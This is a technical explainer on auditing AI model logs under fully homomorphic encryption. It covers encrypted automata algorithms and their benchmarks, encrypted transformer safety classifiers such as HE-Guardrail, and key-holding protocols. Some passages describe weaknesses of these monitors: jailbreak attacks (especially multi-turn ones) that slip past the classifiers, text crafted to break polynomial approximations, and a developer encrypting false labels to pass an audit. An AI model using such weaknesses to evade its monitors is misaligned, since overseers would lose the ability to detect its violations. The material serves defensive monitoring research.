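| Third label, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second label, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First label, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, v(Alert) becomes 1 because a flagged output leads from Alert to Violated, whose value in the row above was 1. In the third row, v(Calm) becomes 1 because a flagged output leads from Calm to Alert, whose value in the row above was 1. The automaton starts in Calm, so the verdict is the last entry in the Calm column, which is 1. The evaluator can see only the starting row, because every row below it is encrypted.

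The evaluator needs only six of the nine multiplexers, because the automaton can only be in Calm before the first label and only in Calm or Alert before the second.

The original algorithm never bootstraps, so the encryption settings limit the length of the log. Banno and colleagues remove this limit in a version they call Offline, which bootstraps the value of every state at a fixed interval, set to 30,000 labels in their experiments.

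Offline suits a finished log, such as yesterday's. With a live log, the evaluator can't start from the end because the log is still growing. It could start again from the newest label whenever one arrives, but producing a verdict after each of 1,000 labels would then take 500,500 rounds of updates instead of 1,000. It would also have to store every encrypted label, at 48 KB each.

### Reverse: one value for each possible future

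The first online algorithm, Reverse, turns the automaton around so that the evaluator can read the log forwards. The reversed automaton Mᴿ accepts a sequence exactly when the original automaton M accepts the same sequence backwards:

Mᴿ(dₙ … d₂ d₁) = M(d₁ d₂ … dₙ).

Offline always begins with the last label of its input. In the backwards log the last label is d₁, which is the first to arrive. So the evaluator can run Offline on the reversed automaton and update its values as the labels come in:

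wᵢ(r) = CMux(dᵢ, wᵢ₋₁(δᴿ(r, 1)), wᵢ₋₁(δᴿ(r, 0))).

Here r is a state of the reversed automaton, δᴿ is its transition table, and wᵢ(r) is the value stored for r after i labels. After each label, the value stored for the reversed automaton's starting state is the verdict on the log so far.

The evaluator builds the reversed automaton once, before the audit, without encryption. It reverses every arrow and swaps the starting and final states. Several arrows with the same label may then leave one state, so the evaluator makes a new state for each set of old states that an input can lead to. If the original automaton has m states, the reversed one can have up to 2ᵐ.

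For the rule about flagged outputs, reversal changes nothing, because two flagged outputs in a row are still in a row when read backwards. The same transition table therefore works for the log 0, 1, 1 in its natural order:

| Step | w(Calm) | w(Alert) | w(Violated) | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First label, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second label, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
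| Third label, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values now have a different meaning. w(Calm) is the verdict on the log as it stands, w(Alert) is the verdict if one more flagged output followed, and w(Violated) is the verdict if two more followed. After the second label, w(Alert) is 1 because another flagged output would break the rule. The third label marks such an output, so the multiplexer copies the 1 into w(Calm).

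Reverse therefore needs one ciphertext for each kind of future that the rule distinguishes. Any of these futures might still happen, so Reverse has to update every ciphertext for every label and can't use the skipping that helps Offline.

### Block: carrying an encrypted state

The second online algorithm, Block, keeps the original automaton. It splits the log into blocks of B labels and runs a variant of Offline backwards over each block once the whole block has arrived. This gives the function

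Tᵢ(q) = the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading block i.

The evaluator computes Tᵢ(q) for each state q that the automaton could be in when the block begins. It then selects the entry for the state that the automaton is actually in, which it knows only in encrypted form. For each block, it does the following:

1. List the states that the automaton could be in at the end of the block, and number them. This uses only the transition table.
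2. Give each state on the list a starting value that consists of its number and one bit for whether it is final.
3. Run the multiplexers backwards over the block. Each possible beginning state now has a ciphertext with the number of the state it leads to.
4. Extract the bits of the current state's number from the result of the previous block, and convert each bit to a TRGSW ciphertext by circuit bootstrapping.
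5. Use these bits as selectors in a table lookup, which picks the right ciphertext from step 3. Its first bit is the verdict, and the rest is the new current state.

If a block has only one possible starting state, as the first block does, the evaluator skips steps 4 and 5 and uses the only result.

Suppose the rule is the same, the log is 0, 1, 1, 0, and each block has two labels. The first block, 0, 1, takes the automaton from Calm to Alert. All three states are possible after two labels, so the state's number takes two bits. For the second block, 1, 0, the evaluator finds that Calm leads back to Calm, while Alert and Violated both lead to Violated. The encrypted number selects the entry for Alert, which is Violated, so the verdict is 1. Block detects the violation even though it straddles two blocks, but only after the fourth label, which is one label late.

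### Counting the operations

The next table gives the number of operations, ignoring constant factors. The log has n labels, the automaton has m states, and the reversed automaton has r states. I is the number of labels between ordinary bootstrappings.

| | Offline | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexers | nm | nr | nm |
| Ordinary bootstrappings | nm / I | nr / I | None, unless B is large |
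| Circuit bootstrappings | None | None | n log₂(m) / B |
| State ciphertexts stored | m | r | m |
| Largest automaton for a formula of length L | 2^(2^L) | 2^L | 2^(2^L) |
| Verdict available | At the end | After every label | After every B labels |

Both online algorithms have the two properties that a continuous audit needs most: their running time is proportional to the length of the log, and their memory use doesn't grow with it.

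Which online algorithm is better depends on how the specification is given. For an automaton with m states, Reverse is worse in the worst case, since r can be as large as 2ᵐ. For a temporal-logic formula, Reverse is better because the bound on the reversed automaton's size is lower. In practice, the evaluator can build both automata before the audit and compare their sizes.

### What Banno and colleagues measured

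Banno and colleagues ran both algorithms on a workstation with 32 cores and averaged five runs of each test. They first used an artificial automaton that counts the 1s in its input and accepts when the total is a multiple of m. It has m states, and so does its reversal. With 50,000 encrypted inputs, a bootstrapping interval of 30,000 for Reverse and blocks of 150 for Block, the running times were:

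| States | Reverse | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 s | 71.4 s |
| 100 | 17.0 s | 87.0 s |
| 500 | 35.4 s | 116.1 s |

Reverse took only 3.3 times as long with 50 times as many states, presumably because the 32 cores could update many states at once. Reverse used 0.34 GiB of memory and Block used 2.72 GiB, whether the log had 10,000 inputs or 50,000. Block needs more because the key for circuit bootstrapping is larger. The test favors Reverse, though, because many real rules need more states when reversed.

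The consent rule has three labels per event. If its automaton reads one label at a time, it has seven states, and its reversal has at most 64, because each reversed state is a set of old states that includes Violated and may include any of the other six. Reverse took 0.34 milliseconds per input on the 100-state counter, so the consent rule should take roughly a millisecond per event on the same machine if the labels are already encrypted. This estimate extrapolates from a counter, but the automaton is clearly not the part of such an audit that takes the most computation.

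The second test used simulated blood glucose readings from patients with type 1 diabetes, one per minute, each encoded as nine bits. The first three rules ran on 12 hours of readings and the others on a week.

| Rule | States | Reversed states | Reverse, per reading | Block, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22.2 s | 184 ms |
| At most 350 from minute 100 to minute 700 | 11,126 | 2,885,376 | 23.6 s | 182 ms |
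| A third timed rule | 7,026 | Too large to build | No result | 49 ms |
| Always at least 70 and below 180 | 21 | 20 | 2.21 ms | 173 ms |
| Low glucose recovers within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 4.19 ms | 206 ms |
| High glucose falls within 25 minutes | 390 | 390 | 5.44 ms | 206.78 ms |

Every run that finished kept up with one reading a minute. The client took 40 milliseconds to encrypt a reading on a single-board computer with a built-in accelerator for AES, a standard cipher, and 1.47 seconds on one without the accelerator.

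### Why the ranking flips

Reverse was 38 times faster than Block for the rule with 390 states, but about 130 times slower for the rule with 2.9 million reversed states. The running times of the two algorithms come from different operations.

Nearly all of Reverse's running time goes to evaluating multiplexers, one for each combination of reversed state and input bit. The largest rule has 2,885,376 reversed states and each reading has 9 bits, so each reading requires about 26 million multiplexers. Across the whole workstation, each multiplexer took about 0.9 microseconds on average, which accounts for the 23.6 seconds. The 390-state rule requires only 3,510 multiplexers per reading.

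On the 390-state rule, Block spent 95% of its time on circuit bootstrapping, which took about 197 milliseconds per reading. This time depends on how many states are possible at the end of a block, and barely on the size of the automaton. In the glucose runs, the number of possible states never exceeded 27, which fits in five bits, so each reading needed at most five circuit bootstrappings.

The automata with more than 10,000 states are large mainly because their states track the time. At minute 300, such an automaton can only be in a state that belongs to minute 300, so Block can ignore the rest. The multiplexers for the 11,126-state rule took 1.35 seconds for the entire 12 hours.

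Reverse can't use the clock. If glucose drops to 60 forty minutes from now, whether that breaks the first rule depends on how many minutes have already passed. Reverse therefore has to treat a drop in forty minutes and a drop in forty-one minutes as different futures, and the combinations run into the millions.

On that workstation, Reverse and Block would break even at roughly 20,000 reversed states for nine-bit readings, assuming that few states are possible at any one time, as with the glucose rules. That assumption fails for the earlier rule that allows at most three external messages in any 100 consecutive events. The rule's automaton has 161,701 states, and any of them may be possible late in the log. The reversed automaton is the same size, because reading the log backwards doesn't change how many messages fall in each 100-event window. At 0.9 microseconds per multiplexer, Reverse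 would take about 0.15 seconds per event. Block would need at least as many multiplexers, plus 18 circuit bootstrappings for the state's number.

An auditor who can wait longer for a verdict can greatly reduce Block's computing time per reading by using longer blocks. If the 390-state rule produced a verdict every hour instead of every minute, the 197 milliseconds of circuit bootstrapping would be spread over 60 readings, or about 3.3 milliseconds each. Block would then be nearly as fast as Reverse. A violation could go undetected for up to an hour, which may be fine for an audit report but not for stopping an agent.

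### Smaller automata and other ways to match patterns

These automata are large partly because each reading is nine bits long and they have to compare it with a threshold one bit at a time. In *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Waga and colleagues do the comparison first and give the automaton one encrypted bit per threshold. This reduced the 390-state automaton to 27 states. The automaton for the first rule in the table shrank from 10,524 states to 703, and its reversed version from 2.7 million to 172,402.

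The whole program became slower on the rules that both versions could run, because the comparison is slow under encryption. The comparison also produces noisier bits, so Reverse had to bootstrap after every 200 inputs instead of every 30,000. If a language model's developer computes the labels before encrypting the log, the auditor can use the small automaton without having to run an encrypted comparison.

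Waga and colleagues also reran the 2022 program on a rented server with 16 virtual processors. Block took 102 milliseconds per reading for each of the first two timed rules, compared with more than 180 on the original workstation. Reverse couldn't run them because the server's 32 GB of memory wasn't enough to build the reversed automata.

*Homomorphic Encryption for Finite Automata* presents a scheme designed for nondeterministic automata, which can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. The scheme is much faster at this task than earlier general-purpose schemes, but its security rests on a stronger and less familiar assumption. Mahmoud Sayed and Mostafa Taha apply encrypted automata to network intrusion detection, according to Carleton University's *Paper accepted evaluation of encrypted matching criteria using homomorphic encryption based FSM*. Their system encrypts the detection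 rules, which are written as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. An auditor could similarly hide the specification from the computer that runs it, which Banno and colleagues don't attempt.

An evaluator can search a finished log for a fixed phrase without an automaton. *Efficient Homomorphic String Search via TFHE* (Narisada, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary search on encrypted text. The number of character comparisons grows with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas an earlier method compared the phrase with every position. Finding a 100-character phrase in a million-character text takes on the order of 2,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. Because binary search needs sorted data, the method fits an archive better than a log that grows with every event. It also finds only the phrase, and can't be used to check whether the user had consented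 beforehand.

### Faster circuit bootstrapping

The most useful advance since 2022 is in circuit bootstrapping, the operation that dominates Block. In February 2024, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2024) announced a method 9.9 times faster than the best existing TFHE method, with keys 15.6 times smaller.

Ha and Lee then found two mistakes in its noise analysis. One step amplified the noise more than the analysis allowed, and another left out a factor. The original team confirmed both problems and published adjusted settings. In an audit, excess noise can flip a bit and put the automaton in the wrong state with no warning to the evaluator. Ha and Lee's corrected version is 3.26 to 7.22 times faster than an earlier method from the same family, depending on the settings.

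Circuit bootstrapping used to take about ten times as long as an ordinary bootstrapping and now takes less than twice as long, according to *Scytale* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026). Scytale, a compiler that turns ordinary programs into TFHE operations, relies on the faster method. It can also convert several bits from the same ciphertext with a single bootstrapping. Block could use this directly because all the bits of its state number are in one ciphertext, but packing more bits into a ciphertext makes errors more likely.

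Shokri and Tsoutsos choose settings that keep the chance of a failed decryption to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If that limit applied to each circuit bootstrapping, a log of a million blocks with five conversions each would have at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of an error. They also provide slower settings with a limit of 2⁻¹²⁸, for cases where an attacker can observe decrypted results and learn from the failures.

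Nobody appears to have rerun Block with the new method, so these figures are estimates. If circuit bootstrapping became five times faster and nothing else changed, Block's time on the 390-state rule would drop from 207 milliseconds per reading to about 50, and Reverse would still be nine times faster. The break-even point would fall from around 20,000 reversed states to around 6,000.

Processing many bootstrappings together improves performance further. *BatchBoot* reports a 43.8-fold improvement over the standard TFHE-rs library, which handles them one at a time, and extends the technique to circuit bootstrapping. One automaton probably couldn't fill a batch because it needs only a few conversions per block, but an auditor could fill one by checking hundreds of rules or conversations at once.

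Graphics processors reduce the time a single bootstrapping takes. In *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*, the encryption company Zama reports times of 53 milliseconds for its first implementation, 2 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 in 2024, and less than one millisecond since then.

None of this helps Reverse much, since it spent only 2% of its time on bootstrapping in the 390-state rule. Reverse needs faster multiplexers, which require faster external products. Taurus, a specialised processor described in *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), has dedicated units for external products and runs TFHE programs up to 2,600 times faster than an ordinary processor. That is a best case for programs unlike Reverse, which would also have to move millions of state ciphertexts in and out of memory. But a hundredth of that speed-up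 would cut the time for the slowest glucose rule from 23.6 seconds per reading to less than one.

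## Labelling text and testing scores while they stay encrypted

Offline, Reverse and Block all start from encrypted labels, so someone has to turn the model's text into yes-or-no labels before the automaton can run. The developer can do this before encrypting the log, or can encrypt the text itself and leave the labelling to the evaluator. The evaluator then either searches for exact words or runs a classifier, a model that judges what a text means.

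| Who labels, and how | What the auditor can detect | What the developer learns about the rules | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, on unencrypted text | Anything the developer's software can recognise | The meaning of every label | The log and the labels |
| The evaluator, by matching exact text | Names, codes and fixed sentences | Almost nothing | The log |
| The evaluator, with a classifier | Meaning, within the classifier's accuracy | Almost nothing | The log |

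### Labels from the developer

The developer has the log unencrypted, so it can run any classifier at ordinary speed, including one far larger than any that runs under encryption. The developer then encrypts one bit per label. For the consent rule, the evaluator is left with roughly a millisecond of work per event.

The developer must know what each label means, which weakens secrecy. A request to mark every reply that mentions a certain chemical reveals much of the rule. The auditor can hide which labels it needs by also requesting decoys. If it requests fifty labels and its automaton uses three, the developer can't tell which three matter or in what order. At 48 KB per encrypted label, the fifty labels take 2.4 MB per event.

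The larger problem is that the evaluator has to trust the developer's labels. A developer that wants to pass can encrypt a 0 for every harmful event, and the evaluator can't tell that ciphertext from an encryption of the correct label. Even an honest developer has to choose a classifier and decide borderline cases, and its interest in the outcome could bias those choices. Proving that the labels are correct requires separate techniques. But labels taken directly from tool calls involve little judgement, so an auditor who already trusts the log's record of tool calls takes on little extra risk by trusting those labels too.

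### Matching exact text

An automaton can read text one bit at a time, just as Banno and colleagues' automata read glucose values. Suppose a model must never mention a secret project called Heron. In the usual computer encoding, the letter H is the eight bits 01001000. The automaton steps through those bits, then through the bits of each following letter, using about eight states per letter.

A list of fifty words with eight letters each would need about 3,200 states. Reverse suits this task because the reversed automaton looks for the same words spelled backwards and is about the same size. Reverse would run about 25,600 multiplexers per character. At roughly a microsecond each, close to the speed in the glucose tests, a 500-character reply would take about 13 seconds. The reply would grow from half a kilobyte to 192 MB, because each of its 4,000 bits becomes a 48 KB ciphertext.

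Encrypting tokens instead of characters reduces the number of bits. Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so each token takes 17 bits. A 500-character reply of about 125 tokens takes roughly 2,100 bits. But the same word can become different tokens depending on capital letters and the space before it, and the automaton has to recognise every version.

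Exact matching can find code names, leaked passwords and card numbers, and check that a required warning appears word for word. It misses paraphrases, translations and any spelling the auditor didn't think of. The auditor has to trust only that the encrypted text is what the model wrote.

### How a transformer runs under CKKS

The evaluator needs a classifier to catch a paraphrase. The best ones are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. The evaluator keeps the classifier's weights unencrypted and applies them to encrypted text.

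The developer still has to prepare the text before encrypting it. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the client splits the text into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts those numbers. An auditor would therefore have to share the lookup table with the developer, or build its classifier on an open model whose table is already public, but it could keep the rest of the classifier secret.

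A CKKS ciphertext holds its values in slots, typically 32,768 of them. The evaluator can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate one, which shifts every value by the same number of slots. The evaluator has to build the whole classifier from these operations.

Packing determines which number goes in which slot. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called features, of which Llama-3-8B has 4,096. Zhang and colleagues devote each ciphertext to one feature and fill its slots with that feature's value for every token. This makes it easy to multiply by a weight matrix. For example, if a new feature is half of one old feature minus twice another, the evaluator multiplies the two old features' ciphertexts by 0.5 and −2 and adds the results, which gives the new feature for every token at once.

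Attention, the step in which each token draws on the other tokens, is harder because it multiplies numbers that sit in different slots. It compares a "query" from each token with a "key" from the others. If qᵢ and kᵢ are the ciphertexts for feature i of the queries and keys, the evaluator computes

q₁ · Rotⱼ(k₁) + q₂ · Rotⱼ(k₂) + …,

where Rotⱼ rotates a ciphertext by j places. The result holds the match between each token and the token j places further on. With j = 1, for example, the rotation lines up the query of token 1 with the key of token 2, the query of token 2 with the key of token 3, and so on.

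Rotations are slow, so designers try to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues' system uses 9,648 rotations for the matrix multiplications in BERT-base, a small language model that developers often use to classify text. An earlier system, THOR, needed 2.3 times as many. The newer system also computes two of the non-linear steps without rotations, which saves another 2,448. Overall, it took 52.8% less time than THOR on the same hardware.

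A text of 128 tokens fills only a small part of each ciphertext, so 256 such texts fit side by side. Batching them suits an auditor with a large finished log, but it delays the results. Zhang and colleagues' 2.36 minutes per text is an average over a batch, so a full batch of 256 would take about ten hours at that rate.

### Polynomials in place of other functions

Transformers also use functions that CKKS can't compute, such as exponentials, divisions and square roots. The evaluator replaces each one with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. A polynomial can follow another function closely over a limited interval, but a wider interval or a tighter error limit requires a higher degree, and hence more work. Fan and colleagues give a bound under which a polynomial is accurate enough if its degree d satisfies

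d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/s).

Here h is half the width of the interval, τ is the largest error allowed, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval's width therefore doubles the degree the bound requires.

Outliers therefore take a lot of computation to handle. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-2-7B and found that inputs to the step that normalises each token's features reached 2,244. Most of these large values came from special tokens at the start of a text. They reduced the largest input to 7.65 by putting a few fixed tokens in front of every text and computing the effect of those tokens once in advance. They also rotated the feature space (a different operation from rotating slots), which spreads one large feature over many smaller ones without changing the model's output.

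The softmax function, which attention uses to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs a trick of its own. For scores x₁, x₂, …, the weight of item i is

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …).

Over a wide interval, exp(xᵢ) varies enormously, so the evaluator computes exp(xᵢ/4), which varies much less. It then divides each result by the Euclidean norm of the whole list and squares it. Doing both steps twice gives exactly the softmax weights. Park and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 15 for the exponential and one of degree 128 for the division.

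These replacements reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary text. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on a small sample of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose from 12.67 with the exact functions to 12.79 with the polynomials.

Unusual text is riskier because it can push a polynomial's input outside its interval, where the output can become huge and make the classifier's score meaningless. Fan and colleagues choose the intervals by running the model on sample texts, and they add safety margins because later texts could still produce values outside the sampled range. An auditor has more reason to worry than most users of encrypted models, since someone might deliberately write text that breaks the classifier.

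All these multiplications use up levels. HE-Guardrail, the system by Min and colleagues, has 17 levels available after each bootstrapping, and evaluating one of its polynomials, which has degree 127, uses at least seven of them. A model with 32 layers therefore has to bootstrap many times. In Fan and colleagues' work, a typical layer of Llama-3-8B took 11.1 seconds, of which bootstrapping took 2.3 and multiplying by the large weight matrices took much of the rest.

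### How fast encrypted language models are

Encrypted inference became much faster during 2026. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that automatically divides the work among several graphics processors (GPUs). Its better software cut the time to run THOR's method for BERT-base from 602 seconds to 24.6 on one Nvidia A100, the type of GPU that THOR's designers had used.

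The times below are for reading a text with 128 encrypted tokens, roughly 100 words of English.

| Source | Model | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR (2025) | BERT-base | One A100 | 602 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | Eight H100s | 4.94 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s |
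| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

Park and colleagues cite a time of 295 seconds, from a 2025 paper, for encrypted Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. The system by You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds, also on eight H100s, which is nearly twelve times faster. Their paper also gives a time of 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s for a later version of Park and colleagues' system, whose designers divided the work by hand. *AscendFHE* (2026) runs encrypted BERT-base and Llama 3 8B on Huawei's Ascend chips, so the method no longer depends on Nvidia hardware.

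Generating text is much slower than reading it, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds per token on their eight RTX 4090s, so a 200-token answer would take almost two hours. They calculated both this figure and the 85 seconds by timing one of the model's 32 layers and multiplying. An auditor's classifier can avoid this delay, because the audited model has already written its reply without encryption and the classifier only has to read it and produce one score.

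The classifier's instructions don't have to slow it down much either. In Park and colleagues' test, only the last 128 of the text's 4,096 tokens were encrypted, and the GPUs processed the rest unencrypted. An evaluator could do the same with the classifier's instructions. Because the instructions belong to the evaluator, it can process them unencrypted without showing them to the developer, then run the classifier on the encrypted reply.

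Zama's *Inference* documentation describes a compromise in which the server computes the linear layers on encrypted data and the client computes attention and the other non-linear functions. This removes the need for polynomials, but the client and server exchange data at every linear layer, about 2 or 18 MB per token in Zama's two examples. The method is a poor fit for an audit because the developer would see the classifier's intermediate results and could change them.

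### Safety classifiers in HE-Guardrail

HE-Guardrail shows that a full-sized safety classifier can work under encryption. Min and colleagues tested three classifiers for protecting an encrypted Llama-3-8B-Instruct from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Llama Guard 3-8B is a separate language model that classifies a prompt by comparing how likely it is to answer "safe" or "unsafe". JBShield uses the protected model's internal representation of the prompt. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to comply.

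The tests covered 2,215 attacks from six families and 1,805 harmless prompts. The share of attacks in the table is an average over the six families.

| Classifier | Attacks it let through | Harmless prompts it rejected | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 38.7% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

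The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as their unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, so nearly all of these mistakes come from the classifiers rather than from encryption. They did worst on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, missing between 98.5% and 99.8% of them. An automaton can combine labels from several turns, but it can't detect a pattern that none of the labels captures.

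Even Llama Guard's few false alarms would add up over a log. It rejected 11 of 805 ordinary instructions in one of the harmless sets. At that rate, if errors are independent, a log of 100 harmless prompts has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, so a rule that reports a violation after a single flagged event would be useless with this classifier.

Min and colleagues ran the protected model on one Nvidia H200 GPU and the classifier on another. They report that the classifiers added no delay, because every classifier finished before the protected model had generated its 200 encrypted tokens. They don't give the times in seconds. In an audit, the audited model runs unencrypted and answers within seconds, so slow generation would no longer hide the classifier's running time.

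Unlike an audit, the system also doesn't check the model's output. Min and colleagues left out output classifiers because these can start only when the answer is complete and would delay its delivery. This isn't a problem for an audit, since the answers in the log have already been delivered. Llama Guard can judge replies as well as prompts, so adapting it to an audit would be fairly easy. Adapting JBShield or GradSafe would be harder, because they need the audited model's internal state, and the evaluator would have to run that model under encryption to get it.

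### From a score to a label

A classifier produces a score, but the automaton takes a bit as input, so the evaluator has to test whether the score reaches a threshold without seeing the score or the result. With Llama Guard, a natural harm score is the model's raw score for the answer "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe".

HE-Guardrail tests encrypted scores within CKKS, using a chain of polynomials that approximates the sign of a number. The result is only approximately 0 or 1. Getting 0.01 instead of 0 is tolerable when the system uses the result once, to choose between an answer and a refusal. But an automaton would carry these errors from one event to the next, and over a long log they could add up to a wrong verdict.

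*Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* avoids this by switching from CKKS to TFHE, which works with true bits and can clean them by bootstrapping. For a score s and a secret threshold d, the procedure is:

1. Start with s as a CKKS ciphertext.
2. Subtract d, which the evaluator holds unencrypted, to get an encryption of s − d.
3. Multiply by a constant, so that the possible values of s − d fill almost the whole range that the ciphertext can represent.
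4. Convert the ciphertext to a smaller number format and extract the value as a TLWE ciphertext.
5. Cut the value into short blocks of bits and keep the leading block, whose first bit is the sign.
6. Use circuit bootstrapping to turn the sign into a TRGSW ciphertext, which can control the automaton's multiplexers.

Steps 4 to 6 work because the two schemes split their range of numbers into the same two halves. In CKKS, one half represents non-negative numbers and the other negative numbers. In TFHE, the same halves represent true and false. Switching schemes changes the ciphertext's format but leaves its value in the same half.

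The scaling in step 3 protects scores that are close to the threshold. Suppose the ciphertext can represent values from −1,000 to 1,000, the conversion adds noise of up to 0.5, and s − d always lies between −1 and 1. The noise could change the sign of a difference of 0.04. If the evaluator multiplies by 1,000 first, the difference becomes 40, and the noise can't change its sign. But the evaluator must know the range of the score in advance, because a value that is too large wraps around to the other half of the ciphertext's range and gives the opposite answer.

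Scaling also cut the total running time by about 30%, because it let Waga and colleagues process only the leading 24 bits of each value instead of 64.

On their rented server, checking the glucose rules took 0.25 to 0.66 seconds per reading, depending on the rule and the algorithm. Switching between encryption schemes took most of that time.

A second test checked whether a car kept a safe distance from the car ahead. Each reading had eight numbers, such as the cars' positions and speeds, and the server computed the safe distance from them under encryption. This took 0.51 seconds per reading with Reverse and 0.57 with Block. Waga and colleagues consider that fast enough to warn a driver, since it is close to human reaction time. But the readings were 0.5 seconds apart, so even Reverse would fall behind on a long drive. Faster circuit bootstrapping would probably let the server keep up.

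An auditor could use the same kind of arithmetic to combine several scores. A rule might flag a reply when 0.6 times its weapons score plus 0.4 times its deception score reaches a limit, with both the weights and the limit kept secret.

### An example with a harm score

Take the earlier rule that a model may not produce two flagged outputs in a row. A classifier gives each reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and the auditor's secret threshold is 0.70. The model writes five replies:

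| Reply | Harm score | Score minus threshold | Label | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.58 | 0 | Calm |
| 2 | 0.74 | +0.04 | 1 | Alert |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0 | Calm |
| 4 | 0.91 | +0.21 | 1 | Alert |
| 5 | 0.83 | +0.13 | 1 | Violated |

The evaluator knows the threshold and the automaton, but every entry in the last four columns stays encrypted. The verdict becomes 1 after the fifth reply.

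The third reply is the most sensitive to error, because a score just over 0.01 too high would move the automaton to Violated two replies early. Encrypted arithmetic can be precise enough to avoid this. In You and colleagues' Llama-3-8B test, the model's final internal values had a relative error of 0.035%. The classifier itself is far less exact, so scores of 0.69 and 0.71 may mean the same thing in practice.

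A secret threshold is also easy to change. If the auditor lowered it to 0.65, the third reply would count as flagged, and the violation would occur at that reply. The developer wouldn't have to send anything new or know about the change.

Either side can compute the score. If the developer computes it using a classifier chosen by the auditor, the developer has to encrypt only one number per reply. Waga and colleagues encrypted a number in 2 to 13 milliseconds on single-board computers, and the evaluator's share of the work would probably take less than a second. The threshold and the automaton remain secret, but the developer knows the classifier and could lie about the scores. This arrangement seems the most practical for rules about meaning, provided the auditor can check the scores.

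If the evaluator computes the score, the developer can't falsify it without falsifying the text. Scoring a short reply with a classifier the size of Llama-3-8B takes from about 20 seconds to several minutes, and switching to TFHE would add less than a second. The evaluator would have to convert the score's format, because Waga and colleagues keep one number in each small ciphertext, as a coefficient of a polynomial, whereas an encrypted transformer leaves its result in a slot of a much larger ciphertext. This means moving the score from the slot to a coefficient and breaking the ciphertext into smaller ones. Park and colleagues already do both for other purposes, so the conversion looks feasible, but it is untested.

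## Who holds the key, who learns the verdict and what leaks

In Banno and colleagues' protocol, a client such as a patient's glucose monitor holds the secret key, and only the client can decrypt the verdict. The server that runs the secret automaton learns only how many inputs it has processed.

This suits a patient, who wants to know about low blood sugar and has no reason to lie about it. In an audit, the developer takes the client's place and the auditor takes the server's, so the auditor does all the computing and then has to ask the developer for the verdict. Karimi and colleagues also criticize the FHE protocols because only the monitored system receives the verdict and the monitor can't verify it. The protocol's protection against a malicious client covers only the secrecy of the specification, so a malicious developer can't learn the automaton but can still report a false verdict.

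### Can the auditor learn the verdict?

Henzinger and colleagues argue that no change to the protocol can let the auditor, who holds the specification, learn whether the log satisfies it without also learning the log. The most obvious change, giving the auditor the secret key, does fail in this way because the same key decrypts both the verdict and every label in the log.

But the claim is too strong in general. Henzinger and colleagues assume a semi-honest developer in their own protocols, and such a developer would decrypt the verdict and forward it if the protocol required this. The difficulty arises only if the developer might lie or shouldn't see the verdict.

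The developer can keep the key without learning the verdict. For each verdict, the auditor picks two random 40-bit codes, one for "violation" and one for "no violation". Circuit bootstrapping turns the encrypted verdict into a selector, which a multiplexer uses to choose one of the codes. The developer decrypts the chosen code and sends it back. It can't tell which verdict the code stands for, and its chance of guessing the other code is about one in a trillion. The auditor needs new codes each time, or the developer could replay an old "no violation" code.

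Nobody appears to have built this into an encrypted monitor. Its weakness is that the developer can't interpret the strings it decrypts, so a cheating auditor could use each string to extract 40 bits of the log.

### Giving the key to someone else

Another solution is to give the key to a separate organisation:

1. The key holder generates the keys, publishes the public key, gives the auditor the evaluation key and keeps the secret key.
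2. The developer encrypts the labels and sends them only to the auditor.
3. The auditor runs the automaton and sends the key holder the single ciphertext that contains the verdict.
4. The key holder decrypts it and announces the bit.

The new assumption is that the key holder and the auditor don't collude, since together they can read the whole log. The key holder also can't tell what it is decrypting, so a cheating auditor could submit a label from the log instead of the verdict and learn one bit per request. The auditor could learn 52 bits a year this way if verdicts are weekly, or one label of every event if there is a verdict after each event.

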